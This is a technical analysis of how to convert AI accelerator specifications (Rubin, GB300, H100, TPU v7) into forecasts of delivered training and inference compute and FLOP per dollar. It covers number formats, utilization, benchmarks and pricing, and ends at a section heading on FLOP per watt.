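In 2025, the two main conventions, FP8 speed and total processing performance (TPP) in FP4, gave figures for Rubin that differed by half, entirely because a sparse rating was treated as dense. They now give the same figure because Rubin's dense FP4 speed is exactly twice its FP8 speed. They still differ for the B300, which counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents by FP8 and 3.8 by TPP in FP4.

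Small differences per chip become large ones when a forecaster extends a trend. Nvidia was shipping the H100 by October 2022 and Rubin in volume about four years later. In that time, speed per package grew 1.4 times a year in FP16 and 1.7 times a year in FP8. Comparing Rubin's sparse FP4 with the H100's FP8 gives 2.2 times a year. Over another four years, that rate would make the 2030 chip 25 times as fast as Rubin, while the FP16 and FP8 rates would make it 4 and 9 times as fast. Most of the extra growth would come from repeating the change from FP8 to FP4, which can't go on for long because only four bits are left to cut.

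Whether Dean's April 2025 forecast for Rubin was too high or too low depends on which format is counted. Dean projected 6 petaflops in FP16, six times the H100. Nvidia's current figure is 4, so the projection was 50% too high. But Dean's unit is TPP, and by TPP Rubin is worth 8.8 H100e, which makes the projected sixfold gain about a third too low. Dean did not anticipate how much of the improvement Nvidia would put into short formats.

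### Dies, packages and rack names

Any error in the chip count multiplies with any error in the FLOP rating per chip. Epoch AI read Huang's six million Blackwell GPUs as three million packages because of small print on his slide: "Blackwell and Rubin are 2 GPUs per chip". Epoch's own revenue-based estimate of about 2.5 million packages for the same period supports this reading, since six million packages would be more than twice that estimate.

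The slide also gave four million GPUs for Hopper, the H100's generation, which has one die per package. Nvidia had shipped fewer Blackwell packages (three million) than Hopper packages (four million), even though the slide's GPU count was 50% higher for Blackwell. At 2.53 H100e per package, the Blackwell shipments came to about 7.6 million H100e, nearly twice the Hopper total.

Rack names changed along with Nvidia's way of counting. Chu and colleagues date the return to packages to late December 2025, and several names now have two meanings:

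| Name | In the March 2025 roadmap | Since early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NVL72 | Blackwell rack, 72 packages | Blackwell, Rubin or Rubin Ultra rack, 72 packages |
| NVL144 | Rubin rack, 72 packages of two dies | Kyber rack, 144 packages |
| NVL576 | Kyber rack, 144 packages of four dies | Eight Oberon racks, 576 packages |
| NVL1152 | Rumored Kyber version, 288 packages of four dies | Eight Kyber racks of Feynman, 1,152 packages |

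The 2025 entry for NVL1152 comes from supply-chain reports in Patel and colleagues, and the 2026 meanings follow their review a year later.

NVL144 is the easiest name to misread. In 2025 it was a rack with 3.6 exaflops in FP4. In March 2026 The Decoder reported an NVL144 with 15 exaflops, based on the four-die Rubin Ultra that Nvidia has since reportedly dropped. Although both names imply 144 GPUs, the newer rack was about four times as fast because it had twice as many packages with twice as many dies in each. The speed per die was about 25 petaflops in both.

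A forecaster can avoid most of this by recording packages, with the number of dies in a separate column, and listing what a rack contains instead of relying on its name.

### How far training has moved to FP8 and FP4

Whether Rubin is worth 4 or 8.8 H100e for training depends on which number format developers use. Developers have traditionally trained large models in 16-bit formats, mostly BF16, which is as fast as FP16 on these chips but covers a wider range of values. Shorter formats save time but lose small differences between numbers, and over a long training run the errors can build up and spoil the model.

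Chu and colleagues read Rubin's design as a bet by Nvidia that most training and inference will move from 16-bit formats to FP8 and FP4. Each Rubin gives a developer 1.6 times the speed of a B200 in BF16 and 3.5 times in FP8, which is a strong reason to switch. The design is evidence of what Nvidia expects its customers to do, but weaker evidence of what they do now.

There is good public evidence that developers use FP8 to train large models. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used it for most of the matrix multiplication in training its 671-billion-parameter V3 model, released in December 2024. In April 2025 Meta said it was training Llama 4 Behemoth in FP8 on 32,000 GPUs. There is less public evidence for FP4, and most of it comes from Nvidia, whose researchers reported in September 2025 that a 12-billion-parameter model trained in FP4 on 10 trillion tokens came close to matching one trained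 in FP8. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish little about the number formats they use in their largest training runs, so the public cases may not be typical of frontier models.

Training in a short format also doesn't mean that every operation uses it. Developers usually keep the most sensitive parts of the model in 16 bits or more, and on Rubin those parts are slow. Suppose that a run does 90% of its operations in FP8 and 10% in BF16 (the split is invented). The average speed is then the total number of operations divided by the total time:

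Rubin: 1 ÷ (0.9/17.5 + 0.1/4) = 13.1 petaflops.

H100: 1 ÷ (0.9/1.98 + 0.1/0.99) = 1.8 petaflops.

If a tenth of the work runs in BF16 and the rest in FP8, Rubin equals 7.3 H100e instead of 8.8, and the BF16 work takes a third of its time. Moving the FP8 work to FP4 would make Rubin about 1.5 times as fast, compared with the doubling on the specification sheet. So even if FP4 training succeeds at the frontier, a forecast shouldn't assume the full doubling.

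### Which figure to use

For training forecasts, dense FP8 on both chips is the best default, which puts Rubin at 8.8 H100e. FP16 gives a sensible low case of 4.0. A high case can fairly compare Rubin's FP4 with the H100's FP8, because an H100 would have to run the same job in FP8. The resulting 17.7 is an upper limit, since the parts of training that stay in 16-bit would reduce Rubin's advantage.

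The utilization rate has to refer to the same number format as the peak. A run that gets 40% of an H100's FP16 peak delivers about 400 teraflops, which is 20% of its FP8 peak. Multiplying the FP8 peak by a utilization rate measured against FP16 therefore overstates the compute delivered by a factor of two. Forecasters make a similar error when they count the switch to a shorter format as faster hardware and then count it again as a better algorithm.

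Inference forecasts can start from dense FP4 on chips that support it and FP8 on those that don't, provided the model keeps its quality in FP4. By this measure, a B200 equals 5.1 H100e, a B300 7.6 and a Rubin 17.7. These ratios compare only arithmetic throughput and can't replace measured speeds, because memory often limits how fast a chip generates text.

A long historical series needs one number format throughout, and dense FP16 is the practical choice because it predates the 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point formats. It understates what recent chips can do for developers who have switched to those newer formats. A second series in FP8, starting with the H100 and plotted separately, can show this. Joining the two series would add a twofold jump at the H100 caused only by the change of format.

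## From rated to delivered throughput

Even well-tuned training software leaves most of a chip's rated speed unused. In June 2026, NVIDIA reported training DeepSeek-V3 at 1,648 teraflops per GPU on its GB300 system, which uses B300 chips. The B300's dense FP8 peak is about 5,000 teraflops, so NVIDIA's own engineers reached about a third of it. A forecast built on peak ratings has to reduce them to account for this gap, and the right reduction depends on the chip, the job and the age of the software.

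### Memory and the roofline rule

An accelerator can only multiply numbers that have arrived from memory. The roofline rule, which Williams, Waterman and Patterson proposed in 2009, turns this into a ceiling on speed:

attainable FLOP/s = min(peak FLOP/s, memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

A program's "operations per byte" is the amount of arithmetic it does on each byte it fetches from HBM. To reach a chip's peak arithmetic rate, a program needs a ratio at least equal to that peak divided by the chip's memory bandwidth. Below that ratio, memory bandwidth limits its speed. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists bandwidths of 3.35 TB/s for the H100 and 8 TB/s for the B200. The B300 also has 8 TB/s, and Nvidia's current figure for Rubin is 19.2 TB/s.

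| | Bandwidth | FP16 operations per byte | FP8 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 3.35 TB/s | 295 | 591 | none |
| B200 | 8 TB/s | 313 | 625 | 1,250 |
| B300 | 8 TB/s | 313 | 625 | 1,875 |
| Rubin | 19.2 TB/s | 208 | 911 | 1,823 |

The B200 needs 625 operations per number fetched in FP16, FP8 and FP4. Its requirement per byte rises from FP16 to FP4 because a byte holds half an FP16 number, one FP8 number or two FP4 numbers. From the H100 to Rubin, the requirement rose by about half in FP8 and fell by 30% in FP16. Rubin's FP4 requirement is no higher than the B300's. The gap between peak and delivered speed is therefore likely to widen modestly for work in short formats.

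The gap could narrow again in 2027. The Next Platform gives 32 TB/s for the original four-die Rubin Ultra and says its 16 memory stacks could in theory reach 64 TB/s. A two-die version with eight stacks would then have up to 32 TB/s and the same peak compute as Rubin, so it would need only about 550 operations per byte to reach that peak in FP8. At half that bandwidth it would need about 1,100, but this seems unlikely because its memory would be slower than what Nvidia ships now.

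Training mostly meets this threshold. Multiplying two square matrices of side *n* takes 2*n*³ operations and moves about 3*n*² numbers. When *n* is 8,192, that is roughly 5,500 operations per number, six times the threshold for Rubin in FP8. Smaller steps between the matrix multiplications do far less arithmetic per byte and take a growing share of the time as the multiplications get faster.

Patel and colleagues divide inference into prefill, which processes the whole input at once and needs a lot of arithmetic, and decode, which produces the output one token (a short piece of text) at a time. During decode for a single user, the chip fetches each weight for one multiplication and one addition per token, so an H100 running in FP8 reaches 6.7 teraflops, a third of 1% of its peak. Operators therefore batch many users. With 64 users, the H100 could reach 22% of its peak and Rubin 14%, so Rubin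 would match the throughput of 5.7 H100s rather than the 8.8 that its FP8 rating implies.

Even that calculation is optimistic, because it omits the stored context that the chip must read separately for each user. Patel and colleagues say larger batches barely help with these reads. They also note that mixture-of-experts models send each token to only a few of their many sub-networks, so each sub-network processes fewer tokens.

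Comparing Nvidia's H100 and H200 is close to a controlled test of the rule. They have the same processor die, so a forecast that counts only FLOP/s would show no improvement, but the H200 has more and faster memory. Wing's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* reports that the H200 delivers up to 1.9 times the H100's throughput on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, although its bandwidth is only 1.43 times as high. The rest of the gain presumably comes from the larger memory, which has room for more users in a batch.

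### Links, power and failures

Chips also lose time waiting for each other. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token must be sent to the GPUs that hold the experts it needs. When Nvidia tuned DeepSeek-V3, overlapping this communication with computation raised throughput by 8%, and balancing the work between groups of GPUs added another 4%.

These losses usually grow with the cluster. According to NVIDIA (2026), Rubin kept above 97% efficiency on DeepSeek-V3 when scaled from 256 to 1,024 GPUs, which is still a small cluster. On the same test, 8,192 GB300 GPUs took 2.02 minutes in June and 1,024 took 8.03 minutes in November, so eight times the hardware gave about four times the speed. This slightly understates the larger cluster's speedup because it ran older software. Larger clusters also process more data per step and tend to need more data in total to reach the same quality, which takes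 extra compute but is not a fault in the chips.

A chip that reaches its power or temperature limit slows its clock. GB300 and GB200 systems have the same FP8 rating, but NVIDIA's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest* finds GB300 systems up to 1.6 times as fast in training. It lists a higher power limit among the causes, along with more memory and faster FP4.

Long runs also lose time to breakdowns, which benchmarks that finish in minutes don't measure. Meta's 2024 paper on Llama 3 reports 466 interruptions in 54 days on a cluster of up to 16,384 H100s, though the company still kept the job productive more than 90% of the time.

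### Utilization in large training runs

Model FLOP utilization, or MFU, is the arithmetic a model needs per second divided by the chip's peak. It excludes work that the software repeats to save memory. The model needs roughly six operations per parameter per token, counting only the parameters that the token uses, plus some for attention, the step that relates each token to the others. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token, and Nvidia reported 6,338 tokens per second per GPU, which comes to about 1,410 teraflops before attention, or 28% utilization. The reported figure of 1,648 teraflops presumably includes attention and gives 33%.

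The Google researchers who introduced MFU in their 2022 paper on PaLM put GPT-3, from 2020, at 21% and their own model at 46%. These are some of the better documented runs since then:

| Run | Cluster | Format | Teraflops per chip | Share of 16-bit peak | Share of FP8 peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 540B, 2022 | 6,144 TPU v4 | BF16 | 127 | 46% | none |
| Llama 3.1 405B, 2024 | 16,384 H100 | BF16 | 400 | 41% | 20% |
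| DeepSeek-V3, 2024 | 2,048 H800 | mostly FP8 | about 340 | 35% | 17% |
| Llama 4 Behemoth, 2025 | 32,000 GPUs, taken as H100s | FP8 | 390 | 39% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-V3, Nvidia's test, 2026 | GB300, size not stated | mostly FP8 | 1,648 | 66% | 33% |

The figure for DeepSeek's own run follows from the 14.8 trillion tokens and 2.66 million GPU-hours the company reported for pretraining. The H800 is a version of the H100 for China with the same arithmetic speed but slower links. The last row is a vendor's tuned test, so it belongs at the optimistic end of the range.

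Many forecasts assume a fixed utilization of 40%. Dean, for example, applies it to every year through 2027. The assumption has held up well relative to 16-bit peaks, with large production runs reaching 35% to 46% from 2022 to 2025, but relative to FP8 peaks it would have been about double the actual utilization. When Meta trained Behemoth in FP8, which has twice the peak throughput of BF16, each GPU delivered about as much throughput as in Llama 3's BF16 training. The models and clusters differ, so FP8 may have prevented a drop, but it didn't double throughput.

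### Benchmarks beside Nvidia's multiples

The most widely used tests for comparing accelerator generations are MLPerf, organized by the industry consortium MLCommons, and SemiAnalysis's InferenceX (formerly InferenceMAX). Chip makers run and tune their own MLPerf entries under common rules, and other participants review them. SemiAnalysis runs its own inference tests daily on several software packages. In August, *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) introduced a newer SemiAnalysis test of the same name, which uses coding sessions with up to a million tokens of context.

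For the step from GB300 to Rubin, the range of available multiples is very wide:

| Measure | Gain |
|---|---|
| Rated dense FP16, per GPU | 1.6 times |
| Rated dense FP4, per GPU | 2.3 times |
| Rated dense FP8, per GPU | 3.5 times |
| Memory bandwidth, per GPU | 2.4 times |
| MLPerf Training v6.1, seven tests, per GPU | 1.4 to 2 times |
| MLPerf Inference v6.1 | 1.95 times |
| MLPerf Endpoints v1.0, three models, per kilowatt | 5 to 10 times, provisional |
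| Nvidia's own AgentX measurement, per megawatt | up to 30 times |

The median speedup across the seven training tests is 1.5x. Only DeepSeek-V3, the largest model, reached the "up to 2x" speedup in Nvidia's headline. The training median and the MLPerf Inference figure, which comes from HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026), are both well below the 3.5-fold rise in the FP8 rating.

If the GB300 still delivered about 1,650 teraflops in the November round, Rubin's twofold lead on DeepSeek-V3 implies that it delivered roughly 3.3 petaflops at launch, or 19% of its FP8 peak. Assuming 40% utilization would give 7 petaflops based on the FP8 peak, about twice what Rubin probably delivers, or 1.6 petaflops based on the FP16 peak, about half. The old 40% rule held because developers trained in 16 bits on chips designed for it, but Rubin is not designed around 16-bit training.

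Production runs on the H100 also achieved 17% to 20% of its FP8 peak. The conversion of one Rubin to 8.8 H100e may therefore also hold for delivered throughput, if the forecaster assumes utilization near 20%. The agreement is partly luck, since the comparison is between a short benchmark and runs that lasted months.

### When tokens per watt outruns FLOP/s

The operating points explain why the tenfold figure is so much larger than the 2.3-fold gain in rated FP4. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) gives them for Kimi K3, a large open model. Both systems had to supply each user with at least 50 tokens per second. The Rubin system, with 32 GPUs, handled 1,024 requests at once and produced 41,414 tokens per second. The GB300 system, with 48 GPUs, handled 48 requests at once and produced 2,210 tokens per second.

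Rubin produced 28 times as many tokens per GPU as the GB300 and used 2.5 times as much power, so it produced 11 times as many tokens per kilowatt. Most of this gain comes from where the speed requirement was set. At that speed, each GB300 GPU served one request on average, which left its arithmetic units mostly idle, while each Rubin GPU could serve 32. If a buyer accepted slower answers, the GB300 could use larger batches, and the ratio would probably shrink a good deal.

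The choice of measured points also matters. The GB300 result was at 56.2 tokens per second per user, comfortably above the threshold, and Rubin's was at 50.4. MLCommons (2026) reasonably refuses to interpolate between points, since doing so can suggest performance that no system reached. But when there are few points, the results may omit capacity that a system has between them.

The same hardware's throughput varies widely with the number of requests it serves at once. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) cites a Rubin result of 48,929 tokens per second with 1,536 simultaneous requests, or about 32 per user. With five requests, the total falls to 804 tokens per second, or 161 per user.

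NVIDIA (2026) reports gains of 5 to 10 times per kilowatt across the three models in this test, though MLCommons has not yet verified the Rubin results. In August, *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) had reported a larger gain of up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt on DeepSeek V4 Pro. NVIDIA took that measurement itself, using the AgentX workload, and SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed it. AgentX sessions reuse more than 95% of their earlier context from storage, so much of the work is moving data, and FLOP/s is a poor measure of how fast a system does that.

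Such claims are fair when both systems run the same model with current software, at a quality users accept and a response speed customers need. They can then help estimate how many users or agents a site with limited power can serve. They don't apply to training and shouldn't be used as multipliers on installed FLOP/s. Overnight jobs, where no one is waiting, probably gain closer to the twofold improvement in MLPerf Inference.

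Epoch AI now offers a separate unit for measuring the world's total inference capacity. Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* rates chips by memory and links between chips as well as FLOP/s. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* uses this index and finds that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. An H100e series would have understated the growth factor by almost half, which is reason enough to keep training and inference forecasts in separate columns.

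### How much software adds after launch

Software improvements after launch can narrow the gap between an accelerator's rated and delivered throughput. *InferenceMAX™* (Chen, Patel and Nishball, 2025) describes software as improving every day, while hardware advances in yearly jumps. On DeepSeek-V3 training, Nvidia raised the GB300's throughput from 1,298 to 1,648 teraflops in three months, a 27% gain on the same hardware. For inference, NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* reports up to 2.7 times the throughput from software alone between two successive rounds, and HardverFokusz.hu reports up to 1.6 times more by the following round. These inference figures are best cases, possibly on different models, so multiplying them together would be a mistake.

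A forecast should include these gains, but only once and with a limit. If the GB300 had three more quarters of similar gains, its training utilization would reach 68% of the FP8 peak, far above any production run in the table. Inference starts much further below the peak, so it has more room to improve. Part of the training gain also came from moving attention from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic, and a forecaster who counts in FP8 has already included that part. Older chips benefit from much of the same work, so the ratio between generations changes less than either chip's speed. Nvidia also tuned for a model whose design it knew, and a developer with a new design has to repeat much of that work.

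### Choosing a discount for a chip that has not shipped

The best starting point is the predecessor's measured utilization in the same number format. The next step is to ask which parts of the job the new chip speeds up. If *a*, *m* and *c* are the shares of the old chip's time that go to arithmetic, memory and communication, then

speed-up = 1 ÷ (*a* / peak gain + *m* / bandwidth gain + *c* / link gain)

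Rubin is a useful test of the formula because the actual result is now known. Suppose the GB300 spends 50% of its time on arithmetic, 30% on memory and 20% on communication (an invented split). Rubin has 3.5 times the GB300's peak FP8 throughput, 2.4 times its memory bandwidth and twice its link speed, so the formula gives a speed-up of 2.7 times. Utilization would fall from 33% to about 26% (33% × 2.7 ÷ 3.5).

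The best training speed-up so far is 2x, about 75% of the prediction. The guessed split may explain some of the shortfall, but immature software is a likely cause. The GB300 had earlier run at 79% of the speed it reached three months later. A launch factor of 0.75 to 0.8 therefore seems reasonable for the first two or three quarters, after which the forecaster can raise it toward 1. Long runs need a further factor of about 0.9 for interruptions. For Rubin, this gives roughly 17% of the FP8 peak early on and 23% once the software has matured.

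The range should be wide, perhaps 15% to 30%. Customers may never match Nvidia's tuning, which is a reason to expect the lower half, but a simpler model than DeepSeek-V3 could achieve a higher percentage.

The same method gives a small gain even for a chip with no increase in FLOP/s. If the two-die Rubin Ultra has 32 TB/s of bandwidth and otherwise matches Rubin, training would run about 16% faster, and utilization would rise by the same proportion. Until Nvidia publishes Feynman's specifications, forecasters can use Rubin's mature utilization of 23%, with its full range, and apply the launch factor to chips that ship in 2028.

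## Projecting FLOP per dollar

The amount of compute that planned spending will buy depends on FLOP/s per dollar. Morgan Stanley, an investment bank, estimates that a Vera Rubin rack costs the largest cloud companies about $7.8 million, compared with about $4 million for a GB300 rack, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%, latest AI systems now cost $7.8 million* (May 2026). Rubin is rated 3.5 times as fast in FP8, but at those prices it provides only 1.8 times as many FP8 FLOP/s per dollar.

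### Three prices

Forecasters tend to confuse three prices. The chip price is what a buyer pays for one accelerator package. The rack price per accelerator also covers its share of the rack's processors, memory, switches and cooling. Total cost of ownership adds the building, power and upkeep over the hardware's life.

Chip cost per H100e = chip price ÷ H100e per package.

Rack cost per H100e = rack price ÷ (packages per rack × H100e per package).

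The ownership cost per H100e is the total cost of a package divided by the number of H100e it provides. The total cost is the sum of the rack price per package, the outside network, a share of the building, and lifetime power and upkeep.

Morgan Stanley puts the Rubin chip at $55,000, which is $6,200 per H100e in FP8. The rack works out at $108,000 per package, or $12,300 per H100e.

Estimating ownership cost requires more assumptions. NVIDIA fits 40,000 Rubin GPUs into a 100-megawatt site, or 2.5 kilowatts each. If electricity costs 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, the building costs $12 million per megawatt and lasts 15 years, and the rack lasts four years (all invented figures), each GPU incurs about $6,000 in electricity costs and $8,000 in building costs over the rack's life. Including the rack, the total is $13,900 per H100e, excluding outside networking, staff and interest. The rack accounts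 for almost 90% of this total. Doubling the electricity price would add 5%, while keeping the rack for six years would cut the cost per year by nearly 30%.

### Prices by generation

Nvidia doesn't publish list prices for these products, so the figures below are estimates. The chip prices for the first three products come from Epoch AI, and the Rubin row is based on Morgan Stanley and one other source. All H100e figures use dense FP8.

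| | Chip price | Chip price per H100e | Server or rack price per accelerator | Same, per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | about $30,000 in 2023, $26,000 in 2025 | $26,000–30,000 | about $34,000 in 2023 | $34,000 |
| GB200 | $33,000–42,000 | $13,000–17,000 | $36,000–49,000 | $14,000–19,000 |
| GB300 | $38,000–49,000 | $15,000–19,000 | $42,000–56,000 | $16,000–22,000 |
| Rubin | $55,000 | $6,200 | $97,000–108,000 | $11,000–12,300 |

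The H100 figure has the best support. Huang disclosed that Nvidia had earned $100 billion from 4 million Hopper GPUs outside China, an average of $25,000 each, although Epoch AI's revenue model implies an average closer to $30,000. The GB200 range is based on rack prices, minus networking and other parts that Nvidia doesn't book as compute revenue. For the GB300, Epoch AI simply added 10% to 20%.

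The Rubin price has the weakest support. Most coverage repeats the same Morgan Stanley analysis, including the exact figure of $7,803,148 that PC Gamer printed, so it counts as one source. In late March, a separate source had told Tom's Hardware that the price was about $7 million. Wallstreetcn (2026) adds that $7.8 million is the price from contract manufacturers, and that it could fall to about $6.7 million if the cloud company buys the memory modules itself. The lower figure may exclude what the company pays for that memory, so it doesn't necessarily mean cheaper compute.

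Mixing sources can distort the price increase between generations. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge* reports that Morgan Stanley puts the 72 GPUs in the GB300 rack at about $2.5 million and those in the Rubin rack at almost $4 million, a rise of 57%. Comparing the bank's $55,000 per Rubin GPU with Epoch AI's central GB300 estimate of $43,000, which is higher than the bank's, gives a rise of only 28%.

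### The gain at each step

The gain in FLOP per dollar is the gain in rated speed divided by the rise in price. The first two steps use Epoch AI's central prices ($26,000, $37,000 and $43,000), and the last two use Morgan Stanley's.

| Step | Price | FP16 per dollar | FP8 per dollar | Dense FP4 per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 to GB200, chip | 1.42 times | 1.78 times | 1.78 times | no H100 figure |
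| GB200 to GB300, chip | 1.16 times | 0.86 times | 0.86 times | 1.29 times |
| GB300 to Rubin, chip | 1.57 times | 1.02 times | 2.2 times | 1.5 times |
| GB300 to Rubin, rack | 1.95 times | 0.82 times | 1.8 times | 1.2 times |

A developer who still trains in 16 bits gets no more FLOP per dollar from the Rubin chip, and 18% less from the rack. The GB300 also lowered FP8 FLOP per dollar, since Nvidia charged more for the same FP8 rating, though buyers got more memory and faster FP4.

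From the H100, with a launch price of about $30,000, to Rubin, at $55,000, FP8 FLOP per dollar rose 4.8-fold and FP16 FLOP per dollar rose 2.2-fold. Over roughly four years, that is a factor of 1.48 per year for FP8 and 1.22 for FP16.

### The measured trend

Rahman (2024) estimated in October that performance per dollar improves around 30% each year. Epoch AI now estimates 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%, for chips sold from the first quarter of 2023 to the last quarter of 2025. At that rate, performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years.

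The newer estimate follows what buyers actually bought. For each quarter, Epoch AI adds up the Total Processing Performance of all the accelerators sold and divides it by what they cost:

performance per dollar = Σ(TPP × units) ÷ Σ(price × units)

It then fits an exponential curve to the 12 quarterly results. It uses chip prices in constant 2025 dollars; without the inflation adjustment, growth is 45%. Google's and Amazon's chips are priced at what those companies pay their manufacturing partners, which makes their FLOP per dollar look better relative to Nvidia's.

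TPP includes the GB300's extra FP4 speed. Refitting the same quarterly data with the GB300 at its FP8 rating lowers the trend to about 40% a year, which is a better match for a forecast that counts H100e in FP8.

The growth was also uneven. Performance per dollar rose 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as Blackwell took over. A curve fitted to data with one such jump depends heavily on where the data start and stop, so the real uncertainty is probably wider than the published interval.

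### The ownership cost in *AI 2027*

Dean assumed that each new H100e would get cheaper every year:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Total cost of ownership" per H100e | $50,000 | $40,000 | $25,000 | $20,000 | $15,000 |
| Data center spending ÷ H100e produced | $55,000 | $54,000 | $36,000 | $24,000 | $17,000 |

The price in the first row falls by 26% a year, so a dollar buys 1.35 times as much compute each year. This growth is slower than Epoch AI's measured trend but close to the FP8 version of that trend.

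The row appears to cover only servers and networking, despite its name. Dean's notes describe one cost measure that excludes buildings and power and another that includes them, and the spending totals are consistently higher than this row multiplied by production. The second row, which divides those totals by the H100e produced, is closer to a cost that includes the building. The first row is better compared with rack prices, and it looks somewhat high for 2025. Dean's figure was $25,000, while Blackwell racks cost $14,000 to $22,000 per H100e and H100 servers cost about $24,000 or more.

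### What sets the price

Nvidia's roadmap has dates and speeds but no prices, and the company can settle those much later. The price depends on what the product costs to make and how much margin the seller can keep:

price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

Epoch AI's *NVIDIA's B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* estimates that HBM accounts for $2,900 of the chip's production cost and advanced packaging for $1,100. The processor dies make up less than 15%, and much of the rest comes from failed packages and power-delivery parts. These costs imply a margin of about 80% on the chip, compared with SemiAnalysis's earlier estimate of more than 85% for the H100. Nvidia's company-wide margin is lower, and Epoch AI suggests this is partly because most Blackwell revenue comes from larger assemblies that probably have lower margins.

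Google's TPU shows what a similar chip costs when the supplier takes a smaller margin. Google designs the TPU and buys it from Broadcom, which arranges production. Google released the v7 generation in November 2025.

| | B200 | TPU v7 |
|---|---|---|
| Production cost | about $6,400 | $4,600–5,500 |
| Price to the buyer | about $37,000 | about $12,000 |
| Seller's gross margin | about 80% | about 60% |
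| Production cost per H100e | $2,500 | $2,000–2,400 |
| Price per H100e | $14,600 | $5,200 |

The B200 and the TPU cost nearly the same to make per unit of FP8 speed, but the B200's price is almost three times as high. Some of that gap arises because the TPU price excludes the cost of Google's design team. Most of it is Nvidia's margin, and closing that part requires no engineering improvement.

### Memory and wafer costs in 2026

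Memory prices rose through 2026, and Nvidia absorbed part of the increase. In August, Moriarty (2026) reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang 'rips the Band-Aid off'* that the company expected a gross margin of 72% to 73% for the following year. TMTPost's *英伟达：伴随产品涨价落地与新一代高毛利产品放量，2028财年毛利率将修复至72%-73%* adds that Nvidia blamed memory prices and expected the margin to reach a low of 71% to 72% in the quarter ending in January, before its own price increases took effect. The effect was small in the quarter that ended in October, for which NVIDIA reported a margin of 74.8%, higher than a year earlier. In November, Shilov (2026) reported in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that rising costs had led Nvidia to revise its pricing strategy for fiscal 2028.

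Under the margin formula, Nvidia can absorb a 10% rise in costs without raising prices if it lets its margin fall from 75% to 72.5%. If costs rise 30%, it has to raise prices by 18% to keep its margin at 72.5%, and a chip that is 18% faster then provides no more FLOP per dollar.

Morgan Stanley puts the cost of memory in the Rubin rack at about $2 million, 435% more than in the GB300 rack. Much of the increase comes from the rack having more memory. Tom's Hardware counts 54 terabytes of memory for the CPUs, compared with 17 in a GB200 rack, and at least $1 million of flash storage, compared with almost none before. Wallstreetcn also lists cost increases of 233% for circuit boards and 82% for chip substrates.

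HBM seems to have risen less per gigabyte. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Pushes Memory Costs Higher* reports an estimate of $4,943 per Rubin GPU, or $17 per gigabyte, compared with about $15 for the B200. The same estimate puts the cost of making two GPUs and a CPU at $38,902, half of it for the CPU's memory. Its memory subtotal seems to include the HBM of only one GPU. With the other GPU's HBM added and the CPU's memory excluded, each GPU would cost at most about $12,000 to make, so Nvidia could cut a $55,000 price substantially if it needed to.

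Wafer prices matter much less than HBM prices. Epoch AI assumes that each wafer used for the B200 costs $17,000, and a 20% increase would add less than $200 to the cost of making a chip that sells for about $37,000. Doubling the price of HBM would add $2,900. That would raise the chip's price by 8% if Nvidia passed on only the added cost, or by 45% if it kept its percentage margin.

### When competition lowers prices

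Custom chips already make compute cheaper for the companies that have them. Dean estimated that Google spent $22,000 on AI servers for each H100-equivalent it added in 2024, while Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and xAI spent $36,000 to $39,000. Google and Broadcom have since begun selling TPUs to outside customers, according to Epoch AI. If this competition cut Nvidia's margin from 75% to Broadcom's 60%, the same chip would cost 37.5% less and FLOP per dollar would rise 1.6-fold, more than it rises in a typical year.

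That can only happen when rivals have chips to spare. TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs use the same scarce HBM and packaging. As long as every maker can sell all it produces, none has much reason to cut prices. Dean expected buyers' competition for chips to limit the gain to 1.2 times in 2027. Rubin has also weakened the case for buying rivals' chips for now, since its chip price per H100e in FP8 is within about 20% of the TPU v7's.

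Some evidence suggests that competition affects accelerator prices. AMD's MI355X has about the same FP8 rating as the B200 and sells for $25,000 to $30,000, roughly a quarter less than the B200. In China, the average price of Cambricon's Siyuan 590 rose 26% in 2025, the year the United States banned exports of Nvidia's H20. Epoch AI thinks the end of an early discount for one large customer also contributed to the increase.

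### A rate for the forecast

FLOP per dollar over the next two years depends mostly on how fast buyers switch to Rubin. Suppose that Rubin takes a sixth of spending on Nvidia racks in 2026 and 85% in 2027, with GB300 racks taking the rest (the shares are invented). At Morgan Stanley's prices, the average cost per H100e falls from about $19,000 in 2026 to $13,000 in 2027. If Nvidia raises Rubin's price by 15%, the 2027 figure is $15,000, the same as Dean's.

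Rubin Ultra could then stall or even reverse the trend. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Rubin Ultra rack costs could reach $21 million* doesn't make clear which design the price is for. If it is for a Kyber rack with 144 four-die packages, each H100e costs about $8,200, a third less than with Rubin. If the packages have two dies, each H100e costs $16,500, a third more than with Rubin.

For 2028 to 2030, a central estimate of 1.35x annual growth in FP8 FLOP per dollar seems reasonable, with a low case of 1.2x and a high case of 1.5x. The low case is consistent with continued shortages and a weak Rubin Ultra. The high case requires either a large improvement with Feynman or a large fall in Nvidia's margin. Most of the gain should come in 2029 and 2030, when Feynman would make up a large share of purchases.

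## Projecting FLOP per watt

Electricity is a small part of the cost of compute, but a site's power supply limits how many accelerators it can run. A Rubin rack is rated 3.5 times as fast as a GB300 rack in FP8 and needs about 1.7 times the power, so the same grid connection supports roughly twice the compute.

### Chip, rack and facility

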